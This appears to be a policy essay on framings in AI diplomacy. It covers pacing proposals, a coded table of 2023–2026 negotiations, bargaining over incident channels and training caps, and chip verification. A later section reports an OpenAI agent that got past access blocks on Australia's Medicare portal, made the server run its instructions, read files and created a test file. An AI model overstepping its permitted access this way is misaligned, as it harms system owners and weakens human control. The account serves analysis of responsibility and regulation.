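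### How Washington and Beijing replied

President Trump rejected the idea the next day. According to Chen in *China state newspaper blasts Anthropics calls to slow AI*, he blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger and said he wanted to keep the lead over China because "whoever wins AI wins". If he believes that literally, winning matters so much that almost any slowdown looks too risky. He also asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express points to an answer from the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it protects them from competitors.

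In Beijing, the state-backed *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Its editors accused Amodei of trying to curb China's development with technological barriers and to shut it out of global AI governance. They didn't deny that AI could escape control, but argued that excluding China would make this more likely. They objected to the proposed remedy and to who would administer it.

American critics asked who would benefit from a slowdown. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely and grants that Amodei's concern is genuine. But he points out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he objects to letting the industry regulate itself. A company in the lead might well gain from a general slowdown, although it would also have the most sales to lose.

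### The Security Council and the White House

On September 23, Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council at a meeting France convened. Altman said AI can be "democratic" only if San Francisco companies don't make the biggest decisions by themselves (Arab News, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*). In its program for countries, OpenAI had used "democratic" mainly to distinguish American AI from Chinese AI, but here Altman used it to ask for public control over companies, including his own.

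Amodei proposed starting with agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. According to Zee News' *‘Too powerful, too intimidating’*, he also asked for ways to verify commitments, common standards for testing models, and a system for notifying other countries of serious incidents. China could accept all of these without giving up its political system.

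Others at the meeting drew different conclusions from the same dangers. Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, said his company had used a Chinese model to defend itself against OpenAI's agents because the model had fewer restrictions than American tools. He concluded that the world needs open models more than ever (Mint, *AI at UNGA 2026*, 2026). Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI, disputed the premise that companies are trapped in a race, calling the race "the product of choices, choices made by the companies themselves" (Yeni Şafak, *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*).

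On September 28, Trump told the UN General Assembly that he would encourage AI and "not rein it in". The next day, however, he and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. It is voluntary and not enforceable in court. Because these measures concern how companies supervise themselves, Meta and Nvidia could sign without endorsing a slowdown, and Trump could sign without accepting foreign rules.

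### Did common risk become a fifth framing?

In calls to pace AI development, the stated danger is AI itself. Governments that use the security framing usually name another state as the threat, whereas Amodei told the Security Council that countries must put aside their differences to face a shared danger. In this sense common risk is a separate framing, although it resembles claims about threats to all humanity, which Buzan and Wæver treated as a kind of security claim.

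The American companies added the new framing to their old ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) supports safety talks with China "while also holding the line on export controls". He praises the White House for agreeing on an incident hotline with Beijing but repeats that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. OpenAI is not known to have withdrawn its complaint that DeepSeek copied its models. Nvidia and Meta still wanted their own government to leave open models alone. DeepSeek and Alibaba do not appear to have made a comparable appeal. The best-known signatories of the July letter all work for American-owned companies.

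The demands on Washington changed more than the demands on China. In July the employees asked for the means to slow down. By November 30 Amodei was proposing a law that would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators. The law might also make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, replied that Congress should ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's attempt to lead on safety also encourages its competitors to race toward superintelligence. People who agree on the danger seem to disagree about whether to open models, slow their development or outlaw them.

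### How company framings reach governments

Lobbying is the easiest way to observe how AI companies promote their framing to governments. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, attended Trump's inauguration in January 2025 and the next day ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the same message through years of appeals by technology executives. In July 2025 the administration called its AI plan "Winning the Race". The similar wording doesn't show that the companies supplied the idea, since American officials had worried about Chinese technology for years.

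The evidence from Nvidia's campaign against export controls is stronger. In July 2025, days after Huang met Trump, the company announced that it expected permission to sell its H20 chip to China again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained on television that he wanted Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack". Huang had been making much the same argument less bluntly.

Companies also adopt governments' language. The executives who signed the September accord accepted Trump's term "super intelligence", and Amodei cites Treasury Secretary Bessent when he warns of a Chinese lead. Lobbying does not always work, as the reception of the pacing proposals showed. Chesterman observes that technology companies increasingly accept regulation in theory but oppose specific proposals, although Amodei's November outline is an exception.

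Staff move between AI companies and governments. Michael Kratsios, who told the Security Council in 2025 that the United States rejected centralized control of AI, had been an executive at Scale AI. Tarun Chhabra, who helped lead the American delegation in Geneva in 2024, later went to work on national security policy at Anthropic. George Osborne, the former British finance minister, joined OpenAI to run its program for countries. These moves show that companies and governments have access to each other's thinking, but Kratsios had also served in Trump's first administration and may have held his views before he joined Scale AI. There are few public records of what such people argued inside government.

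The influence of technical advice is harder to trace. Governments need the companies' expertise to write workable rules, and executives openly gave advice at the Security Council briefing. Two days after Amodei recommended a system for notifying countries about incidents, the United States and China announced a channel for that purpose. But Arab News reported on the day of the briefing that the two governments had already discussed one, so his recommendation probably did not cause it.

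There is even less evidence for China. Liang attended a meeting with Premier Li Qiang in January 2025 and another with Xi a month later, but no published record shows that he changed a Chinese position. The party also has more power over companies than the US government does, so DeepSeek's talk of sharing may follow official policy as much as shape it.

Control of information may matter most, because governments learn much of what they know about frontier models from the models' developers. Amodei's claim that progress sped up drastically in the summer of 2026 rests largely on what companies report about their own work. In November he announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that nobody outside the company had seen the original date. The blogger accepts that Anthropic probably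 did postpone something, because the prospectus for its share sale had already mentioned a delay of more than a month. A false statement there would carry legal risk. Amodei says that embedded evaluators have since begun work at Anthropic. They could check such claims if the company lets them publish their findings.

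## Do the framings predict which AI agreements succeed?

In the AI negotiations of 2023 to 2026, the way governments framed a dispute was only weakly related to whether they reached an agreement. The amount of change a proposal required of them was more closely related to the outcome. Both patterns are based on a handful of cases, and governments may choose a framing because they already expect a deal or want to avoid one.

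A direct test would record how each side described a dispute before talks began and compare that with the result. It is unclear whether anyone has published such a test for AI. Natorski instead examines texts that governments had already agreed on in the UN, the OECD and other forums. He finds the same three ideas throughout: AI opens a new era, its spread is inevitable, and it brings both opportunities and dangers. Ideas that appear in nearly every agreement can't explain why some talks succeed and others fail. His sample also contains no failed talks, because they produce no agreed text.

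### How the comparison works

The table below compares 14 negotiations and proposals. Each has one main framing, depending on what its proposers stressed most:

- security, if the threat is a hostile state, an armed group or a weapon;
- common risk, if the threat is AI itself;
- sovereignty, if the complaint is about who has authority;
- ideology, if the parties appeal to a political system or its values;
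- access, if countries or peoples want a fairer share of the technology or a say in its rules, which some of them call self-determination.

A proposal is slight if governments could accept it without changing anything. Promises to keep meeting or form working groups count as slight. A proposal is moderate if governments would have to set up or keep something specific, such as a law or an expert body, and deep if they would have to give up something they want to build or use.

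Success has four steps: talks, an agreed text, commitments carried out, and changed behavior. The last column gives the highest step each case had reached by the end of November 2026. Zero means governments are not known to have held formal talks on the proposal. A text counts as agreed once governments have signed or announced it, or the responsible body has given final approval. An asterisk means the United States or China took part but refused the text.

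| Case | Proposers' framing | Other side's framing | Change demanded | Checks needed | Parties | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley declaration, 2023 | Common risk | China: sovereignty | Slight | None | 28 countries and the EU, with rivals | 2 |
| US-proposed UN resolution, March 2024 | Access | No open opposition | Slight | None | All UN members | 2 |
| Chinese-proposed UN resolution, July 2024 | Access | No open opposition | Slight | None | All UN members | 2 |
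| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Ideology | Unclear | Moderate: pass or keep laws | Reports by the parties | Over 50, mostly allies | 2 |
| US–China statement on nuclear weapons, 2024 | Security | Security | Slight | None agreed | Two rivals | 2 |
| Paris declaration, 2025 | Access | US: ideology | Slight | None | About 60 signatories, rivals present | 2* |
| UN resolution on the Panel and Dialogue, 2025 | Access | No open opposition | Moderate: create both | Public record | All UN members | 3 |
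| REAIM declaration, 2026 | Security | Unclear | Slight | None | 85 countries, with rivals | 2* |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | Access | US: sovereignty | Slight | None | 87 countries, with rivals | 2 |
| US–China incident channel, 2026 | Common risk | Common risk | Moderate: report incidents | Partial | Two rivals | 2 |
| San Francisco Declaration, 2026 | Security | China, from outside: ideology | Slight | None | Ten partners | 2 |
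| Autonomous weapons talks, 2026 | Security | Security | Deep: ban or limit weapons | Intrusive | 128 states, with rivals | 1 |
| Russian draft at the UN, 2026 | Access | Procedure | Slight | None | All UN members | 1 |
| Limits on frontier training | Common risk | US and China: security | Deep: train smaller models | Intrusive | US, China and others | 0 |

One coder, who knew the outcomes, assigned the codes. Some talks had no public opening statements, so the coder relied on what leaders said around that time. For example, the coder classified the Chinese side of the incident channel as common risk partly because of Xi's remarks in Shenzhen about keeping AI under human control, reported in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

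Several codes are debatable because governments mix framings. The American speech against the UN's scientific panel in February 2026 appealed to sovereignty but also warned of "controlled surveillance societies" (quoted by WTOP), so it could be coded as either sovereignty or ideology. The two sides can also frame the same text differently. American officials presented the San Francisco Declaration as a matter of economic security. Asked about it by a reporter, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that nobody should draw ideological dividing lines in AI or form closed blocs, according to Sky News Arabia.

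### The counts

| | Cases | Text agreed | Of these, refused by the US or China | No agreed text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **By framing** | | | | |
| Access | 6 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Security | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Common risk | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Ideology | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **By depth** | | | | |
| Slight | 9 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Moderate | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Deep | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Access, security and common risk each have one case without an agreed text, so the framing hardly separates successes from failures. Depth separates them better, since governments agreed on a text in 11 of the 12 slight and moderate cases and in neither of the two deep ones. If the three failures fell at random among the 14 cases, the chance that they would include both deep cases is 3 in 91, or about 3 percent. This overstates the strength of the evidence, because the cases are neither random nor independent.

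The Russian draft is the only slight proposal without an agreed text, and it still needed the full General Assembly's approval. If the Assembly adopts it, every slight and moderate proposal in the table will have led to an agreed text. However, the draft faced far more opposition than the UN resolutions of 2024 and 2025.

Sovereignty was not the proposers' main framing in any of the 14 cases. Only the other side invoked it, when China wanted to keep its own rules or the United States objected to central control. This might suggest that states invoke sovereignty mainly to refuse proposals, although rivals can also agree on it when they object to the same outsider. In Shenzhen on November 19, Trump, Xi and Putin declared that state consent is "of paramount importance" and that the International Criminal Court must not abuse its jurisdiction. The full text, Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads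 of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four points and doesn't mention AI.

The table has the least evidence about the results that matter most. Only the 2025 UN resolution reached step 3, when governments created the Panel and the Dialogue as promised. No case has good evidence of step 4, so these cases can't show whether a framing leads governments or companies to build AI differently.

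### Cases that share a framing

Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons failed to agree to negotiate binding rules on autonomous weapons in December 2021 and again in November 2026. Between the two conferences, the United States and China agreed in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The parties to both sets of talks spoke about security and human control. But the Lima statement required almost nothing, while binding rules would stop armies from using weapons they expect to need.

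About 100 countries wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons fairly soon, but the UN talks ended without them, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Seven of these countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed formal negotiations. The United States, Russia and Israel were opposed, and because the convention's 128 members decide by consensus, they settled on two more years of work by government experts. Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the members agreed to "develop" an instrument because some delegations would not accept a mandate to "negotiate" one. The experts will also recommend whether the instrument should be binding.

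Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and pointed out that the month before, in a General Assembly committee, 163 states had called for negotiations (Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026)). Both reactions are reasonable, because the members had agreed on how to continue but not on any limit.

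A UN vote that is not in the table comes closer to a controlled comparison. In 2024 the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved a text on military AI by 165 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea opposed. The text refers to arms races, miscalculation and a lower threshold for war, so it is clearly framed around security. But the committee asked states to cooperate "on a voluntary basis" and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views mainly on subjects other than autonomous weapons, according to the UN's *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. The United States, which has resisted a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, did not vote against this text or abstain.

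The 2025 UN resolution and the Russian draft are both access cases that concern the Panel and the Dialogue, but only the Russian draft divided the UN's members. Framing doesn't explain the difference, since both have the same one, and neither does depth, since the 2025 resolution was more demanding. Russia's sponsorship and growing US hostility to UN texts are more likely reasons.

### Cases that share an outcome

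Governments reached step 2 under four of the five framings. The Council of Europe's members and partners appealed to shared values, the New Delhi participants to wider access, the Bletchley participants to a common danger, and the signatories of the San Francisco Declaration to security. All four texts required little change from governments that already had suitable laws and policies.

Countries can also sign the same agreement without sharing a framing. At Bletchley, the British hosts stressed catastrophic risks, and China signed the declaration even though it had just published an initiative that put sovereignty near the center. In New Delhi, the hosts wanted AI to spread and the Americans wanted to avoid central control, so a text that required little could satisfy both.

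A different explanation is that the American government changed. Four of the five texts concluded before Trump returned to office in January 2025 had American and Chinese support. The fifth, from the Council of Europe, had American support, and China did not take part. Only four of the nine later cases led to a text that neither country refused after taking part. Both deep proposals are among those nine, so the table can't fully separate the effect of depth from that of the new administration.

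The earlier talks on autonomous weapons offer a little evidence. In 2021, Russia, the United States, India and Israel were chiefly responsible for blocking negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021). Human Rights Watch campaigns for a ban, but the countries it names overlap with those in the 2026 reports. The Biden administration proposed a voluntary code of conduct instead, which won little support. The American objection to binding limits on these weapons therefore predates Trump's second term.

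### The warning channel

The US–China channel for AI incidents is a good candidate for a deal because both sides could gain from it while giving up little. They still have to decide which incidents to report. Paul Triolo suggests in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that one likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

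Suppose they rate incidents from 1 to 10. The United States is willing to report anything rated 4 or higher, and China, which worries more about exposing its systems, will report only those rated 7 or higher. Any threshold between 7 and 10 is acceptable to both. At 7 they would report the hospital, which might rate 8, but not a brief intrusion that rates 4. In Fearon's terms, a bargaining range exists, but the most useful agreement may lie outside it. (These ratings are invented.)

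The commitment problem is mild because a government that reports an accident gives its rival little extra power in the next negotiation, as long as it can keep technical secrets out of the report. If one side stops reporting, the other can stop too. Triolo thinks the reporting channel could stay useful in tense periods, but that its durability depends on how the two governments protect sensitive information.

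Some incidents would be hard to verify from abroad. The owner of a foreign website may notice an intrusion, but nobody abroad will notice a model that briefly escaped its controls inside a company's own network. Triolo points out that both governments would first need rules requiring their own AI companies to report serious incidents, because a government can't pass on what a company hasn't told it. The channel may therefore need new obligations for companies at home, even though it places few demands on the two governments' dealings with each other.

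### A cap on training

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers a much more demanding bargain, assuming that the NATO countries and China agree to cap the computing power used to train any one model. A fixed cap would slow AI development without stopping it, and would become less strict over time, because developers could still improve their data and methods. If they doubled what they got from each unit of computing power every year (an invented rate), a model trained at the cap after five years would be equivalent to one trained with 32 times as much computing power today.

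The bargaining range depends heavily on how dangerous each government thinks AI is. Suppose both value the added safety at 10. The cap would cost the United States 12, because it might lose part of its lead, and China 5. The United States would refuse a plain cap, since it would be worse off by 2. But China would gain 5 from the deal, so it could offer a concession worth between 2 and 5, perhaps on minerals, and both governments would come out ahead. If the American government valued the added safety at only 4, it would need a concession worth at least 8, and China would not pay it. (These numbers are invented too.)

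A framing could matter here if it changed what leaders believe. An American president who came to see AI as a shared danger would value the added safety more, and a deal could become possible. Using the language of common risk without believing it would leave the calculation the same. Finke assumes that the signatories fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s. He reasons that prominent American and Chinese figures have signed a statement comparing the two dangers, and that governments willing to negotiate a cap would probably share that view. Trump's dismissal of extinction fears as a conspiracy to help China suggests that this assumption didn't hold in 2026.

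The commitment problem is much worse for the cap than for the warning channel, because a country that left the cap early could gain a lasting advantage. Finke would let a party withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. He bases this figure on how quickly a rival outside the agreement could catch up. The fastest frontier data center so far took about four months to build, and the fastest schedule for one using a gigawatt of power is 12 months. But a signatory that already had a large data center could also withdraw. If the others started building when it gave notice and needed 12 months, it could train without limits for eight months before they were ready. That is longer than the American lead over China, which he puts at about seven months.

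Some researchers have proposed that signatories hold digital keys to each other's AI hardware, so that any of them could halt a violator's work by withholding its key. This would provide the kind of enforcement that Walter found important in ending civil wars. It would also give a rival control over hardware that hospitals and banks may rely on. Finke considers the more pessimistic case in which no such keys exist. A country's main reason to comply would then be its reputation.

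### Checking large training runs

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, is more hopeful about verification because frontier training needs enormous data centers and chips from very few suppliers. Many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, while each of the goods that nuclear exporters control has 6 to 59 manufacturers. He estimates that a training run in 2030 could draw five gigawatts, about as much as a city of a million people.

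He proposes random audits, usage reports from data centers, and a registry that gives each advanced chip an identity number. An auditor could also send a coded challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't reply in time may be busy with training that nobody declared. The auditor would learn whether the chip was in use but not what it was computing. This partly answers the objection that inspectors can't tell from outside what a data center is doing, and it would expose fewer secrets than a full inspection.

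Belfield proposes that an international agency, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, check national rules for frontier AI. Only countries whose rules passed could import the best chips. This would turn the chip controls that Beijing resents into a reward for complying. For China to accept this, though, the United States would have to be willing to sell it those chips, and in November 2026 the American government was tightening access. China would also have to trust that the agency wouldn't change its standards once China complied.

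The scheme depends on computing power remaining the main source of progress. Belfield accepts that the scheme would be much less attractive if developers learned to train across many scattered sites or found far more efficient methods. Distillation may already be such a method.

### When a cap would end

Governments also need to know how a cap would end. Finke compares eight precedents, including the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the Biological Weapons Convention and the Paris climate agreement. None sets out how to tell when its goal has been met and the treaty can lapse. Their exit terms deal mainly with states that want to leave early, as when the United States quit the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and North Korea announced its second withdrawal from the NPT in 2003.

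An AI cap is different because many of its supporters want to lift it once AI is safe enough. Finke uses his own judgment to grade possible conditions for raising the cap on four qualities: how accurately they track the danger, how easily the parties can verify them, how much sovereignty they preserve, and whether earlier treaties offer a good precedent.

| Condition for raising the cap | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty preserved | Precedent |
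|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed period ends | Low | High | Medium | High |
| No serious AI incidents occur | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project takes over development | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Safety research and society's defenses improve enough | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

Keeping the cap until AI is safe enough is the condition tied most closely to the danger, but it is also the easiest to argue about. If an expert council had to certify safety, a government that is behind could urge it to wait, and a government that is ahead could urge it to certify sooner. A fixed period avoids this dispute, but companies could spend its last year stockpiling chips for the day it ends. Under a rule based on incidents, someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an incident.

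Finke recommends a compromise in which the cap would last five years while a new organization proposed the conditions for relaxing it. If the parties couldn't agree on those conditions, they could extend the cap for two years or let it end. He leaves the hardest question for later because he thinks governments will learn from living under the cap. But postponing it also invites the hard bargaining that Fearon expects over long-lasting terms, and each government would know that the cap would lapse if the talks failed and the parties didn't extend it.

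### Does the framing come first?

Even if the table had shown that common-risk framings nearly always succeed, that would not show that the framings caused the success, because governments might have chosen them when success was already near. A president has good reason to talk about shared dangers when about to announce a hotline, and about sovereignty when about to reject a treaty.

The American government used both kinds of language in September 2026. At the Security Council, its representative opposed global governance of AI and shifting responsibility to international organizations, according to CNews. The same month, the White House announced the incident channel with China. Washington wanted the channel and didn't want global governance, but its view of the technology probably didn't change between the two statements.

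A framing can be strongly correlated with success even when it has no effect on the outcome. In a hypothetical set of 100 negotiations, 50 are promising and 50 are not. Governments reach agreement in 90 percent of the promising talks and 10 percent of the others, regardless of the framing they use. They speak of common risk in 40 of the promising talks and 10 of the unpromising ones. Talks with the common-risk framing then succeed 74 percent of the time (37 of 50), compared with 26 percent (13 of 50) for the rest.

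Depth has a similar problem. Negotiators often weaken a text until everyone can sign it, so an agreement's shallowness may be a result of difficult talks rather than the reason they succeeded. The table makes this worse because its depth ratings are usually based on the final text for successful cases and on what supporters wanted for failed ones. If the autonomous weapons talks were coded by their final text, a mandate for two more years of work, they would count as slight and as having reached step 2. The cap on training would then be the only deep proposal.

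Governments may also try the easiest subjects first. George Chen of the Asia Group, a consulting firm, told Ng that Washington and Beijing might start with farm trade, which is simpler than AI or chip controls, to show results and build trust. If negotiators also start with the easiest AI subjects, the early record will make AI look easier to negotiate than it is. Many hard proposals never reach a conference, so they aren't counted as failures.

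### A better test

Researchers could avoid some of these problems by coding each framing before anyone knows the result. They might collect every official statement from the three months before a negotiation opens, remove names and dates where possible, and publish their coding rules in advance. They would also judge depth from the opening proposals, so that later compromises couldn't affect it.

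Two people should code the statements independently. Simple agreement between them can mislead, because they would sometimes agree by chance. A common measure, Cohen's kappa, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of statements on which the coders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose they agree on 80 percent of the statements, and each assigns 50 percent to security, 30 percent to sovereignty and 20 percent to ideology. They would agree by chance on 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38 of the statements, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.38)/0.62, or about 0.68. Many researchers would call that acceptable. A much lower kappa would suggest that the categories are too vague to predict anything. Speeches like the American one on the UN panel would be a good test of the categories.

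The sample should include failed talks and proposals that governments declined to discuss. Researchers could find the latter in published national proposals, withdrawn UN drafts and companies' appeals to governments. They should also check every case after the same interval, perhaps two years, because an agreement from 2023 has had more time to show results than one from November 2026.

The main obstacle to testing whether the framings predict success is that there have been far too few negotiations over frontier AI. A study would need about 93 negotiations with each framing to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 50 and 70 percent, at the usual 5 percent significance level. Researchers could instead study separate clauses, or compare what each country says before a UN vote with how it votes. Either would give them hundreds of observations, but clauses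 in the same treaty succeed or fail together, and a vote is only an early step toward an agreement.

An experiment would deal with reverse causation more directly. Researchers could show officials from several countries the same proposal, such as a duty to report AI incidents, and randomly describe it as a matter of security, sovereignty or common risk. They could also randomly vary its depth, for example by adding inspections. If officials accepted the duty about equally often under every description but much less often with inspections, that would support the pattern in the table. Officials who answer a survey don't have to face a legislature or a rival afterwards, so the result would apply more to their first reactions than to what their governments would sign.

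## Do existing dispute categories fit AI?

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent accessed non-public files on an Australian government website while looking for health statistics. Australia's dispute was with a foreign company rather than another state, and much of it concerned how long the company took to admit what had happened. Conflict researchers also sort disputes in ways other than the four usual categories.

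### Two other schemes

The Militarized Interstate Disputes (MID) data cover cases since 1816 in which one state threatened, displayed or used military force against another. Coders record whether a dissatisfied state wanted to change territory, another state's policy, that state's regime or government, or something else.

Hardly any AI dispute would count as militarized, because governments have so far used licenses and speeches rather than military force in their disputes over chips and models. One that did turn military would probably go under "policy", along with disputes over arms sales or the treatment of refugees. A crisis over Taiwan would go under "territory", even if the island's chip factories were a major cause.

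The American political scientists Richard Mansbach and John Vasquez took a much broader approach in *In Search of Theory* (1981). They define an issue as a contest over proposals for who gets which stakes, in which companies as well as states can take part. Stakes may be concrete, like land or money; symbolic, like a flag on a rock; or transcendent, like a belief about how people should live. They also expect hostile parties to care less about what a stake is worth than about who gets it. This fits the US–China chip dispute well, since each government judges most proposals by which side they would put ahead.

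| | MID data | Mansbach and Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| Can a company be a party? | No | Yes |
| US limits on chips for China | No entry | Chips and sales (concrete), technological leadership (symbolic) |
| The Medicare portal | No entry | Files, prompt warnings and penalties (concrete), trust in Medicare (symbolic), human control of machines (transcendent) |
| What the coder loses | Nearly every AI dispute, and the detail of the rest | A fixed list that allows disputes to be counted and compared |

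Two researchers may list quite different stakes for the same dispute. To calculate success rates, they would also have to group the stakes, which would bring back something like categories.

### The Medicare portal

OpenAI had asked an internal model to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, Australia, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government wishing it the ‘best’*. The model lacked the usual safeguards of public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance program.

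An OpenAI model breached Australia's Medicare web portal early on June 19, Australian time. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents the government gave to parliament, quotes OpenAI's explanation that the model found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. "The AI agent found a way around those blocks," Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said, in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The model read parts of some program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records.

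OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12. On September 10, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff noticed the email about 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness, rated its impact "low" and took the portal offline. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute both learned of the breach nine days after the email.

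By October 6, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five Australian federal and state government sites, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, apologized at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney that day. He said OpenAI's staff had thought of the breach as "a technical situation" and so had contacted their technical counterparts rather than ministers (KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*).

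| Category | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty | Foreign software entered a government system without permission | OpenAI claimed no authority in Australia, which is free to make its own rules |
| Security | Australia's signals intelligence agency investigated, and the government withheld its full review, apparently for national security reasons | No enemy was involved, and ministers called the impact minor |
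| Ideology | Australia plans binding rules for AI companies, while Washington prefers voluntary ones | Both countries are democracies, and the complaint was against a company |
| Self-determination | Australians might claim authority over data about themselves | The agent is known to have reached only aggregate statistics and technical files, and no people's right to govern itself was at stake |

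Sovereignty and security fit best, but the same two categories would apply if a foreign spy agency had stolen the files. Australia would have treated spies as adversaries, whereas it invited OpenAI to explain itself and began writing rules that OpenAI said it would welcome. Ideology could become more relevant if the US government objected to those rules. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) notes that the US government has already criticized Australia's ban on social media for children under 16. None of the four categories covers Albanese's complaint about late notification.

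### Who was responsible?

Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* quotes Loris Degioanni, founder of the cybersecurity company Sysdig, who argues that an agent's autonomy always starts with the tasks, tools and access a person gives it. On this view, OpenAI is responsible. But the government also ran an old portal with a serious flaw and failed to notice the intrusion. Kwon agreed with a suggestion that the intrusion might never have come to light without the company's email.

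Criminal law doesn't settle the matter. Under Australia's criminal code, the basic offense of unauthorized access requires that a person intend to access restricted data and know that the access is unauthorized. OpenAI says it did not intend the breach, and it is unclear what would legally count as knowledge on the agent's part. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that several Australian experts nonetheless called for charges. The federal police told the inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

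The government responded in November by accepting 18 recommendations from a rapid review. It plans a regulator that can penalize companies for failing to report incidents quickly or refusing independent checks of their models. It will also consider a new offense of failing to take reasonable steps to prevent an AI model from causing harm. Australia adopted a similar offense for foreign bribery in 2024, so that prosecutors would not have to prove that a company's leaders knew of a bribe.

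California has sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, and its complaint also cites the Australian websites. The state is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). No court has ruled on the allegations. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). California may therefore do more than Australia to penalize a breach of Australian systems.

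### When a state answers for a private act

Australia could have complained to the United States instead. International law generally doesn't hold a state responsible for what private companies do from its territory. The main exceptions, which the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001, cover state organs, bodies legally empowered to exercise governmental authority, private actors acting under a state's instructions, direction or control, and conduct that a state later adopts as its own.

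The test for control is strict. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels in Nicaragua. But it did not attribute the rebels' abuses to the United States, because the evidence did not show that the US government had effective control of the operations in which they occurred. The US government influences which models OpenAI releases and to whom, but nothing suggests that it directed this research, so the breach is almost certainly not an act of the United States under international law.

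States also use hackers as proxies. Lawfare's *Cyber Operations Against Medical Facilities During Peacetime* describes how states delegate the work, orchestrate it, or merely approve or permit it. Permission alone would usually fall short of control. AI agents could make this harder to police, since a government could run a hostile operation and blame a malfunctioning agent. Chesterman proposes minimal transparency rules under which people could always trace an AI system's actions to a human, a company or a state. In the Medicare case OpenAI identified itself, but a less transparent developer might not.

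Due diligence is a separate duty, and it can apply even when a private party commits the harmful act. In 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and gave no warning. The court said that a state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts contrary to the rights of other states.

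Governments disagree about how far this duty extends to computers. In 2015 a group of UN experts, including Americans, Russians and Chinese, recommended a similar but voluntary norm for cyberspace. Australia's published view is that a state that knows of such an act and can stop it should take reasonable steps to do so.

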